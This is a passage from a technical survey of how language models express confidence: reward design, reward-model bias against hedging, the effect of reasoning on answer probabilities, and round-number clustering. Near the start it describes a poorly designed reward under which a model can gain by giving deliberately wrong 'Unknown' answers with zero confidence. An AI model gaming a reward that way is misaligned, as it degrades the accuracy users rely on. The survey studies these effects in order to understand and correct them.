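Overconfidence-4 penalises confidence that is too high less than confidence that is too low, and Underconfidence-4 does the opposite. With perfect training, both would end at 0.6, so the difference matters only when training is imperfect. Tan and colleagues tested such rewards on three small open models and found roughly the predicted order. Correctness-only training gave the most overconfident model in most runs, even though that reward does not favour high numbers.

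A badly designed reward can push confidence to 0. If the squared penalty counts double, an honest answer receives $p - 2p(1-p)$ on average, which is negative when $p$ is below 0.5, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 receives 0. On the hard questions in a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, one model's accuracy was 9.6% with this reward and 21.0% with correctness alone. Some replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, so this kind of training can create an atom at 0.

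If instead both $f$ and $g$ increase with $c$, the slope is positive for every $p$, so the best number to state is always the highest one available.

### Reward models that penalise hedging

Experiments in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) suggested that the reward models used in RLHF favor replies that state high confidence. The researchers made two copies of the same reply and attached a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when people had rejected the reply.

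They also compared stated confidence on CommonsenseQA before and after preference training, using Llama3-8B trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, and Tulu-2-7B trained with DPO. Both models spread their answers more widely over the 0–10 scale before this training and used mostly the highest scores afterward.

To test whether the reward model was responsible, Leng and colleagues retrained it to reward high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. PPO with the corrected reward model produced better calibration than PPO with the original, even when both used the same prompts asking for confidence. This is stronger evidence than the before-and-after comparison, because the runs differed mainly in their reward model.

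Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied confidence expressed in words instead of numbers. They gave an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening of a possible reply. Plain statements such as "It's" received an average score of 4.03, strengtheners such as "I'm certain it's" received 0.82, and weakeners such as "I think it's" received −1.86. Plain statements therefore scored 5.89 higher than weakeners. Under the KL-penalised optimum, that difference would multiply the odds of a plain statement over a weakener by about 360 even at $\beta = 1$, although developers can rescale rewards before training.

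The human choices behind such reward models showed a much smaller effect. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The raters therefore penalised hedging but did not favour expressions of certainty. This suggests that Leng and colleagues' reward models may have been penalising low numbers rather than rewarding high ones. Their test compared high numbers only with low ones, so either would have produced the same preference.

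In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements with added words of certainty. A model that stops hedging can therefore sound certain without using such words.

The bias against hedging persists in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the OpenAssistant model and one that led a standard leaderboard. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%.

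The preference for high stated confidence is less uniform. Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the right answer to each question and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. They compared this label with whether the reward model had ranked the right answer first. The rank correlation was 0.35 for the best model and 0.001 for the OpenAssistant one, so some newer reward models tend to favour higher stated confidence on questions they judge correctly. Fein and colleagues did not train language models with these reward models, so their results confirm the bias but don't show how it affects a trained model's confidence.

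### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

If rewards cause the pile-up, rewarding calibration should undo it. A good test would measure AUROC as well as ECE, because ECE can be low even when every answer gets the same score. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so it is 0.5 when every score is the same.

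Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, fine-tuned models with a Brier loss computed directly from the probabilities of the tokens 0 to 100. If $q_i$ is the probability of writing the number $i$, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

The expected loss is provably lowest when the model puts all the probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. Ideal training therefore makes the model choose a single number with certainty for any one question. Scores spread out across questions only if the chance of being right varies and the model can detect this.

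For Llama 3.1 8B, the average ECE over five question sets fell from 0.277 to 0.108, while AUROC rose from 0.592 to 0.674. Because AUROC rose, the model must have done more than lower all its scores by the same amount. But most of the improvement came from lower scores overall, and neither ECE nor AUROC measures how many different values the model used.

Damani and colleagues tested the reward more directly by adding the Brier term to the correctness reward. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.37 with correctness alone to 0.03, and AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, with almost the same accuracy. The correctness-only model stated nearly the same confidence every time, so adding the Brier term must have spread the scores out at least somewhat. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number reduced its ECE only to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an ECE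 of 0.09 without this analysis, so most of the effect came from the reward.

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report that three open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of replies before reinforcement learning. After Qwen3-8B was trained with Damani and colleagues' reward, its three most common confidence values made up 68% of replies on mathematics tests. With four other calibration rewards, the share was between 77% and 96%, and the highest figure came from a method that allows only ten values. Wang and colleagues give no matching figures for the untrained model, so we don't know how much training changed the spread, but the values were clearly still concentrated afterwards.

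Their explanation is that reinforcement learning updates a model using only the numbers it writes. If the model writes the value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the gradient on that value's logit is $\pi_i(u_i - J)$, where $u_i$ is the expected reward for writing $c_i$ and $J$ is the average reward over all values. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model writes 0.95 with probability 0.99 and 0.50 with probability 0.01. Under the Brier reward, 0.50 has the higher expected reward, but its probability rises slowly because the model rarely writes it, so the gradient raising its logit is only about 0.002. If the model wrote the two numbers equally often, that gradient would be about 0.051, or 25 times as large.

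The effect on ranking is less clear. AUROC fell during training with three of the five rewards, from about 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. But on the mathematics tests, four of the five rewards gave a higher AUROC than the untrained model's 0.719. Damani and colleagues' reward gave 0.824, compared with 0.732 after correctness-only training. The training runs with falling AUROC kept only questions that the model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, which may have made ranking harder than on the tests.

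Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on its own replies before reinforcement learning. They replaced the confidence stated in each reply with the average of the model's success rate on that question over 50 attempts and the reply's own score, which was 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. They used equal numbers of examples for each of 100 confidence values. After reinforcement learning with Damani and colleagues' reward, the three most common confidence values made up only 21% of replies on the mathematics tests. ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086, and AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863. With all five rewards, starting from the fine-tuned model gave a wider spread of confidence values, a lower average ECE and a higher average AUROC.

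But a wide spread of scores can come with worse calibration. After the balanced fine-tuning alone, the model was right on 94.6% of GSM8K questions but had an ECE of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for the original model. When Wang and colleagues skipped the balancing, 61% of the target scores were exactly 0 or 1, and the fine-tuned model put 75.6% of its scores at those extremes, compared with 14.5% after balanced training. The unbalanced version had a slightly worse ECE (0.164 against 0.142) but a slightly better AUROC (0.817 against 0.799). Its large point masses came from the training targets, and its scores still separated right answers from wrong ones.

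## How written reasoning settles the answer before its probability is read

Reward-based training can widen the logit gap between two answers, and a model can widen it further within a single reply by writing out its reasoning before answering. If the text ends with "so the speed is 72 km/h, which is option B", the next answer letter is almost certain to be B, whether or not the calculation is right. The probability of that letter then measures how well the answer agrees with the text, rather than the chance that the model could have reasoned its way to another answer.

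### Two probabilities for the same answer

Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the reasoning text and $a$ the answer. A score read after the reasoning is the conditional probability $\pi(a \mid x, z)$. The probability that the model ends up at $a$, whatever text it writes, is a sum over all possible texts:

$$m(a \mid x) = \sum_{z} \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(a \mid x, z)$$

Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) call this sum the answer marginal in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*. It concerns the possible answers to one question, unlike the marginal distribution of confidence, which covers many questions.

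Suppose a model writes ten equally likely reasoning texts. Six conclude A and four conclude B, and after each text the model gives the stated conclusion a probability of 0.999 and the other answer 0.001. Any single reply has a score of 0.999, but the marginal probability of A is

$$m(A \mid x) = 0.6 \times 0.999 + 0.4 \times 0.001 \approx 0.60$$

The probabilities being averaged must all be for the same answer. If each of the ten replies is scored on the answer it chose, the average is 0.999 again. The entropy of the model's answer is 0.97 bits before the model writes anything and about 0.01 bits once the text is complete.

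If the logit gap after every text were 17 or more, all ten replies would score exactly 1 in float32. This could help explain Qwen2.5 72B's many exact scores on GSM8K, but not GPT-4o Mini's on MMLU, because that model wrote no reasoning there.

The marginal probability measures how often the model reaches A, which isn't the chance that A is right either. If all ten texts contained the same mistake, the marginal probability would be close to 1 for a wrong answer.

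### Confident answers that contradict each other

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) reports a real counterpart to the six-to-four example. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B reasoned through each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond 64 times. Bahuguna measured the logit gap between the chosen letter and its best rival in each reply. Replies that disagreed with the model's most common answer to the question had a median gap of at least 20.4. This is above the float32 limit of 16.6, so at least half of these minority answers would score exactly 1 if no other token had a noticeable probability.

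The gap was somewhat informative about which questions were hard. Across all questions, right answers had a gap above 10 more often than wrong answers did, by 5.9 percentage points. Between right and wrong answers to the same question, the difference was −1.4 points (95% interval −5.0 to 2.2), so the score did not detectably help in choosing between the model's competing answers.

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, ran seven models on MMLU with two prompts. One prompt asked for only the letter of the answer, and the other asked for at least three steps of reasoning first. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen option in all seven models, and raised it more for wrong answers than for right ones.

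The effect on calibration depended on how much reasoning improved accuracy. Over all questions, ECE rose for five models but fell from 0.21 to 0.18 for GPT-4o Mini and from 0.13 to 0.11 for GPT-4o. Fu and colleagues then kept only the questions on which both prompts led to the same option, so accuracy could not change. On these questions, ECE rose for all seven models, including from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.12 to 0.14 for GPT-4o Mini. Reasoning inflated the scores of both GPT models too, but over all questions their accuracy gains more than offset the inflation.

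### Masking the answer in the reasoning

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested this mechanism by editing the reasoning. They studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their term for the way reasoning text makes its own conclusion predictable is "implicit answer conditioning". In replies from Qwen3-VL-8B, they masked every exact occurrence of the final answer in the reasoning, then recomputed the probability of that same answer, so accuracy did not change. As a control, they masked an equal number of randomly chosen tokens.

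Their main metric was the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The table gives the ratio for sequence probability, the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

| Reasoning text | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Original | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |
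| Answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |

The questions in OK-VQA require knowledge from outside the image. On the 3,900 where the answer appeared in the reasoning, masking that answer recovered about 94% of the lost ranking quality, while random masking recovered 19%. This is strong evidence that the written answer itself distorts the score.

On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, masking the answer recovered only about a fifth of the loss. A calculation can determine its result even when the result is masked, so much of the conditioning remains. Masking can also damage the reasoning. In the control, masking random tokens made the ranking worse than masking nothing.

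Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length does not explain the inflation. Welch and colleagues also tracked the probability of the eventual answer as the model reasoned through MathVista questions, and it rose at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers. Raising every score by the same amount would preserve the ranking, but a score of 0.9 can rise by at most 0.1, so scores crowd together near 1. The remaining differences between scores partly reflect how firmly the model states each conclusion.

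In an extreme version of the experiment, Welch and colleagues had the model reason and answer repeatedly on 200 MathVista questions, with all its earlier replies still in context. After one round, the log probability of the answer moved close to 0, which means a probability close to 1. This saturation is nearly a point mass, but the experiment does not give its size because they did not count how many values were exactly 0.

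### When the answer becomes fixed

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point in a reasoning text where the answer settles. They cut each text after every sentence, added a phrase that forced the model to answer immediately, and recorded the probability of the first answer token. They call the sentence with the largest rise in this probability the commitment boundary.

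For gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, the largest rise in confidence was 4.6 times the second largest, at the median of 3,119 texts on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The step confidences were also bimodal, with most values near the level before any reasoning or the level after all of it.

Part of this two-peaked pattern comes from the method. Scalena and colleagues dropped texts if the model was already right without reasoning or if its confidence in the right answer rose by less than 0.5. They then rescaled each text's confidence to start at 0 and end at 1. A text whose confidence rose from 0.20 to 0.75 therefore ends at 1, so the upper peak is not a point mass at probability 1. Rescaling doesn't affect the ratio of 4.6, because it divides both rises by the same number, but selecting texts with large gains may affect it.

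A sudden rise in probability also doesn't require a sudden change in the logits. Suppose the logit gap between the eventual answer and its only rival grows steadily from −6 to −2, 2 and 6 over three sentences. The probability of the answer goes from 0.002 to 0.119, 0.881 and 0.998. The second rise is 6.5 times as large as each of the others, although the gap grew by 4 each time.

A second test also supports the view that the later text matters less. On problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, Scalena and colleagues changed 20% of the numbers either before or after the boundary. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the changes came before the boundary and in 95% when they came after. The comparison is somewhat biased toward this result, because the model still had the intact earlier reasoning when the later numbers were changed, but had no later text to correct the errors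 when the earlier numbers were changed.

The boundary came after 13–23% of the reasoning for Google's gemma-4-26B and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), five models similarly wrote 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. Much of the later text is checking and expressions of doubt, so a reply can sound hesitant long after the probability of its answer has settled.

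### Agreement across samples

The share of sampled replies that reach the same answer is a direct estimate of that answer's marginal probability. In the six-to-four example, ten replies would give A an agreement score of about 0.6. Welch and colleagues computed this score from ten samples per question and compared its ranking quality with that of sequence probability, with and without reasoning. The figures are again prediction rejection ratios for Qwen3-VL-8B, but on the full question sets.

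| Question set | Sequence probability, without → with | Agreement, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (naming breeds) | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.525 → 0.264 |
| OK-VQA | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert-level problems) | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
| MathVista | 0.432 → 0.219 | 0.345 → 0.684 |

Agreement improved on the three sets that require knowledge or reasoning but fell by half on pet breeds. Part of the improvement comes from a weak baseline, because when a reply is a single token with no reasoning before it, ten samples only roughly estimate a probability that the model outputs exactly. With reasoning, the samples add information that no single reply contains.

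Sampling alone isn't enough, though. Welch and colleagues also averaged the log probabilities of the ten sampled answers, each measured after its own reasoning. On MathVista, the ranking quality of this average fell from 0.440 without reasoning to 0.279 with it. The average has the same flaw as averaging the ten scores of 0.999, because it doesn't measure whether the answers agree.

Text-only results are less favourable to agreement. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched the thinking mode of two Qwen3 models on and off without changing their weights, and sampled eight replies per question on five question sets. With thinking on, the 8B model's AUROC for agreement fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four sets. The 32B model showed the same pattern. Qwen3 can still write out its working when thinking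 is off, so this is probably a comparison of shorter and longer reasoning, whereas Welch and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning.

Althoubi also found that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. The probability that two wrong answers matched rose in all ten combinations of model size and question set, including from 0.379 to 0.509 for the 8B model on MATH-500. Shared errors raise agreement without improving accuracy. In Bahuguna's highest-agreement group on GPQA Diamond, Qwen2.5-7B's most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time.

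Althoubi weighted each vote by a confidence score in 280 combinations of method, model and question set, and none was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighted vote picked the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time. One reason may be that nearly equal weights barely affect the result. In the six-to-four example, giving every vote a weight of 0.999 leaves the ratio at six to four.

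In the 8B model, the weight of the answer's log probability in a linear combination of six confidence signals was +0.129 with thinking off and −0.176 with it on. The sign did not flip in the 32B model. The negative weight means that, with the other five signals held fixed, a higher probability went with more errors. Used alone, the log probability might still rank answers in the right direction.

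Agreement scores also have point masses. With ten samples, agreement can take at most ten values, and if the model reaches an answer 90% of the time, all ten samples agree on it with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. But a score of 1 here is partly due to the small sample size, and more samples would separate many of the tied questions.

Averaging token confidence over the entire reasoning text would take less compute than sampling, but it doesn't measure the same thing. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested a version that takes the lowest average over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this score mostly reflected the text's length. Once corrected for length, it had an AUROC of 0.486 on MATH-500 and 0.520 on GSM8K, no better than chance.

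### Verbalised confidence after reasoning

Reasoning can improve a model's written confidence even where it harms token probabilities. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six question sets. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Higher accuracy does not fully explain this. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its counterpart (57.0% against 64.0%) but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

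Most of these pairs also differ in training, but Yoon and colleagues ran a further experiment with the weights held fixed. They gave the non-reasoning GLM-4 three examples of reasoning that explores alternatives and backtracks. Its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796.

Calibration depended on what the reasoning contained. When Yoon and colleagues cut another model's reasoning down to the parts that supported its final answer, accuracy on TriviaQA barely changed, but ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161, slightly worse than with no reasoning. A model can use rejected alternatives and corrections as evidence of doubt when it writes a confidence number, but the next answer token only has to match the conclusion. In one example from Yoon and colleagues, the answer stayed the same throughout the reasoning while the stated confidence rose and fell.

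*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title, which suggests that verbalised confidence can still follow a model's commitment to an answer even when it is better calibrated.

Reasoning also spreads stated confidence across only part of the scale. Yoon and colleagues had models choose one of ten confidence bands. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct chose the bands centred on 85% and 95% for more than 80% of its answers. A reasoning model built on the same base used a wider range but rarely chose a band centred below 55%. When the researchers removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" from its reasoning, it chose the 65% and 95% bands almost exclusively. ECE worsened from 0.042 to 0.109, but AUROC improved from 0.782 to 0.837 because the answers at 95% were mostly right and those at 65% mostly wrong.

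## Why verbalised confidence falls on a few round numbers

A model writes its confidence token by token, like any other text, and usually assigns most of the probability to a few familiar numbers, such as 90, 95 and 100. The method used to pick each token can then narrow these to a single number.

### From several likely numbers to one

Suppose a model gives 95 a probability of 0.40, 90 a probability of 0.35 and 100 a probability of 0.25. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the model writes 95 every time. On another question, the probabilities might be 0.40 for 95, 0.35 for 60 and 0.25 for 50. The model writes 95 again, although the probability-weighted average is 94.5 for the first question and 71.5 for the second. Both scores add to the point mass at 95, and this difference can't be seen in the written replies.

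Sampling in proportion to the probabilities would produce 95 in only 40% of replies to the first question, but the rest would still be 90 or 100. Greedy decoding therefore explains why one number repeats, but the preference for round numbers is already present in the probabilities.

Some models write numbers one digit at a time, which adds another distortion because greedy decoding can miss the most likely number. If the probabilities are 0.30 for 85, 0.26 for 95, 0.24 for 90 and 0.20 for 98, the most likely first digit is 9, with a total of 0.70. Greedy decoding therefore writes 9 and then 5, even though 85 is more likely than 95.

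Averaging a model's possible confidence answers, weighted by their probabilities, recovers some of the detail lost by keeping only the greedy choice. In an example from *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), a model split evenly between "High" (70%) and "Medium" (50%) has a weighted average of 60%. For a fine-tuned model that wrote numbers, using the average instead of the greedy choice changed its four performance scores by at most 1.8 points. The difference was larger when the model had seen few examples.

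Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, applied the same idea to single digits. If $x_1$ is the tens digit and $x_2$ the units digit, the score is

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(x_1 = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(x_2 = d)$$

With this formula, the number of distinct scores from Qwen3-32B rose from at most 12 per dataset to between 630 and 2,227. The finer scores ranked answers only slightly better, with average AUROC rising from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE barely changed.

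The formula has no term for a third digit, so it counts the 1 in 100 as 10. In the example with 95, 90 and 100, it would give 72.7 instead of 94.5. The error is small when a model assigns little probability to 100.

### How concentrated the numbers are

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that models such as GPT-3.5 and Vicuna stated confidence in multiples of 5, mostly between 80% and 100%.

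Dai and Wang measured the pattern in six newer models, using greedy decoding on 3,136 questions from MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

| Model | Most common number | Share of replies | Share of the three most common | Different numbers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 |
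| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 |

These figures need independent support, because other results in the same paper look wrong. Dai and Wang report GSM8K accuracies of 78% for GPT-5.2, 75% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 62% for Qwen3-30B, but Zellinger and Thomson measured 95.4% for Qwen2.5 72B, an older model. Dai and Wang might have extracted or marked the answers incorrectly. A lack of reasoning doesn't explain the gap, since they asked for step-by-step solutions.

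Gemini's results are also inconsistent. The model was right on 78% of all questions and on 79% of those where it wrote 100, so about 69% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones were tied at 100. Even if its other scores ranked the remaining answers perfectly, its AUROC could not exceed 0.57. The paper reports 0.79, but even the figures for the most favourable single question set allow at most 0.64.

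The reported entropy of Gemini's numbers, 0.95 bits, is also too low. Sorting the replies into three groups (100, the next two numbers and everything else) already gives 1.16 bits, and separating the numbers within each group can only increase the entropy. Qwen3-30B's accuracies on the three question sets average 64%, but the summary table gives 68%.

The counts of each number may still be right, because counting doesn't require marking the answers. Other studies support the general pattern, though not the exact shares.

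Merdjanovska and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison. On SST-2, 872 film-review sentences to label as positive or negative, Qwen3-32B gave only eight confidence values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. More than half of its replies were exactly 95, and none were 0 or 100. Across four classification datasets, the five most common values made up an average of 92% of Qwen3-32B's replies and 96% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. With reasoning switched on, the shares were 89% and 90%.

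*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* reports an even larger atom. Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, gave a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. None of the four models compared answered more than 49.4% of the questions correctly, so about half or more of Gemma's answers with a confidence of 100 were wrong.

In Cacioli's tests of seven small models, the share of stated confidences at 95 or above ranged from 72.4% to 96.8%. Two models never stated a confidence below 50 in more than 500 replies. Across these studies, models use a few high numbers, but the most common one differs between models.

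### What happens when the scale changes

Dai and Wang tested whether models choose confidence numbers for their meaning. If they do, an unusual scale should lead to unusual numbers. The test changed the scale's end points but kept their descriptions, so the lowest number always meant no confidence and the highest always meant absolute certainty. The table gives the percentage of replies that were multiples of 5, and its last row gives the percentage if a model used every whole number on the scale equally often.

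| Model | 0–100 | 0–97 | 0–73 | 3–38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 89.1 | 76.8 | 58.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7 | 85.3 | 71.2 | 59.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90.1 | 87.5 | 74.8 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 92.1 | 89.5 | 78.4 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.3 | 92.8 | 82.6 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5 | 93.8 | 82.4 | 65.2 |
| Equal use of all numbers | 20.8 | 20.4 | 20.3 | 19.4 |

The 0–97 scale gives the clearest evidence. On the usual scale, Gemini wrote 100 on 68.4% of questions. If those replies had meant absolute certainty, most should have become 97 on the new scale. But 97 is not a multiple of 5, so at most 6.2% of Gemini's replies can have been 97. The rest of the 100s may have moved to a lower round number or stayed at 100. The paper's measure of invalid replies can't show which, because it doesn't count numbers that exceed the top of the scale by less than 5% of its width.

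Models also adapted poorly to a scale from 60 to 100. If a model rescaled its scores correctly, 90 on the scale from 0 to 100 would become 96, and its replies would cover the same proportion of both scales. Instead, the range containing the middle 90% of replies shrank from 12.4% of the scale to 7.2% for GPT-5.2, and from 7.8% to 3.1% for Qwen3-30B, which is about one point on the new scale.

Because the paper's other figures have problems, these tests are suggestive rather than conclusive, and they would be inexpensive to repeat. The same applies to its recommendation of a 0–20 scale, which gave the lowest ECE for all six models (for example, 0.05 instead of 0.08 for GPT-5.2).

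Merdjanovska and colleagues found little benefit from a shorter scale. When they asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 9, the five most common values covered 99% of replies from both Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A measure of how well the scores identify answers to reject changed by 0.003 and 0.002 respectively.

Their experiment also shows that the scale can create an atom at 1. On the same SST-2 sentences, Qwen3-32B never wrote 100 on the 0–100 scale, but most of its replies on the 0–9 scale were 8 or 9, which become 0.89 and exactly 1 after division by 9.

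Asking for a labelled category instead of a number can spread out the replies, but it can also disrupt the task. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Gemma 4's choices among ten labelled classes varied enough to analyse on MMLU-Pro, while its numbers did not. But when Cacioli used a ten-class prompt, five of the seven small models stopped answering the questions properly. Their accuracies were between 0.2% and 4.2%, compared with 59–76% for models asked for a number. The ten-class prompt told models to classify their confidence without reasoning or explanation, which may have drawn attention away from the question.

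### Round numbers in the token probabilities

Dai and Wang also checked whether greedy decoding was responsible for the round numbers. On MMLU, multiples of 5 made up 94.2% of GPT-5.2's replies with greedy decoding and 88.1% with sampling at temperature 1, which follows the model's own probabilities. For Llama 4 Maverick, the share fell from 88.7% to 81.4%, so most of the preference remained in both models.

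Dai and Wang then looked at the probabilities directly. Among the five most likely tokens, multiples of 5 had 92.4% of the probability for Llama 4 Maverick and 94.1% for Qwen3-235B. However, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B writes each digit as a separate token. If Qwen3-235B does the same, you can't tell from its first token whether a two-digit number is a multiple of 5, and Dai and Wang don't explain how they dealt with this.

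Dai and Wang attribute the preference for round numbers to how often they appear in pretraining text. The token probabilities fit that explanation but don't test it, because the study included no count of numbers in any training text. A direct test would compare models trained on texts with different proportions of round numbers.

### How people round probabilities

People also prefer round numbers, so models may have learned the habit from human writing, as *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* suggests. When survey researchers ask people for the percentage chance of a future event, the answers heap substantially at multiples of 10 and 5 (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018, *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*).

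The published version, *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations* (2022), covers answers from the US Health and Retirement Study between 2002 and 2014. About half of the respondents rounded less coarsely near 0 and 100 than in the middle, while about 5% did the reverse. People also used 25 and 75 more often than other numbers ending in 5. Each person's rounding pattern was fairly stable from one survey wave to the next.

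People's finer answers near the ends of a scale could help explain why models use 95 and 98, but models seem to prefer 95 more strongly than human rounding would predict. In *The visual analog rating scale of health-related quality of life*, people rated their health on a scale up to 100. Of their scores, 89% ended in 0 and only 9% in 5. More than half of Qwen3-32B's scores on SST-2 were exactly 95. The comparison is loose because rating one's health is a different task from judging an answer.

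People and models also use the middle of the scale differently. Some survey respondents answer 50 to mean "I don't know" rather than an even chance. Qwen3-32B never wrote a number below 60 on SST-2, although a random guess between the two labels would be right half the time. Human rounding may explain why models choose multiples of 5, but the lack of low numbers needs another explanation, such as training that rewards confident wording.

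### Doubt in words and in numbers

A model may express doubt in words but still give a number that conveys certainty. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested Qwen3-4B on 450 short stories, each paired with a question. The evidence settled the question in 150 stories and left it open in the other 300. In one of the open stories, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one, and the question is whether it is in the blue one.

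On the unsettled questions, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it completed a sentence in words, where "might" counted as uncertain and "is" as certain. The rate was 27% when it could answer "I don't know". When it rated its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave a 5, the only rating that counted as certain, in 80% of cases.

The numeric result may overstate the problem, because in that version the model rated its confidence without first writing an answer. A 5 could therefore also mean certainty that the story left the question open.

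Mazzaccara and colleagues then looked for internal patterns of activity, called features, that made the model express uncertainty. When they amplified 20 of these features, the model corrected 32 of 34 errors in words and 30 of 82 errors in the "I don't know" version, but only 1 of 241 numeric errors. In the numeric errors, the token "5" had an average probability of 0.95, so the alternatives that greedy decoding passed over had little probability on average. This result comes from one small model with its thinking mode off, and larger models may behave differently.

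### Confidence in competing answers

A standard multiple-choice question has only one right answer, so a model's confidences in the options should add up to 100%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested whether they do by having six open models rate each of the four options in MMLU questions separately. The ratings took three forms: P(True), a written percentage, and a phrase such as "very high" converted to a number.

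The average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on the form, when the option appeared as the model's own answer, and from about 135% to 243% when it appeared in the user's message. Scores of at least 80% for all four options would have totalled at least 320%, so the models must have scored some options below 80%. Low scores, though rare when a model rates its chosen answer, can therefore appear when it rates the alternatives.

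*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) uses these totals to correct the scores. The model generates competing answers and states its confidence in each. The method then divides the original confidence by the total, or by 1 if the total is less than 1. This can separate answers that share the atom at 0.95. Suppose a model states 0.95 for its answers to two questions. On the first, it gives two rival answers 0.60 and 0.30, so the total is 1.85 and the corrected score is 0.51. On the second, it gives two rivals 0.05 each, so the total is 1.05 and the corrected score is 0.90.

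The correction is more complicated when the generated answers overlap. Two wordings of the same answer can both be right, so their confidences can correctly add up to more than 1. The paper notes that the alternatives may not be mutually exclusive and extends its formula to allow for overlap.

### Atoms inside the interval and at 0

Because most of these atoms lie between 0 and 1, the mixed distribution needs a more general form, which allows an atom at any value $a_j$, with probability $w_j$:

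$$F(x) = \sum_j w_j\,\mathbf{1}[x \ge a_j] + \Bigl(1 - \sum_j w_j\Bigr) G(x)$$

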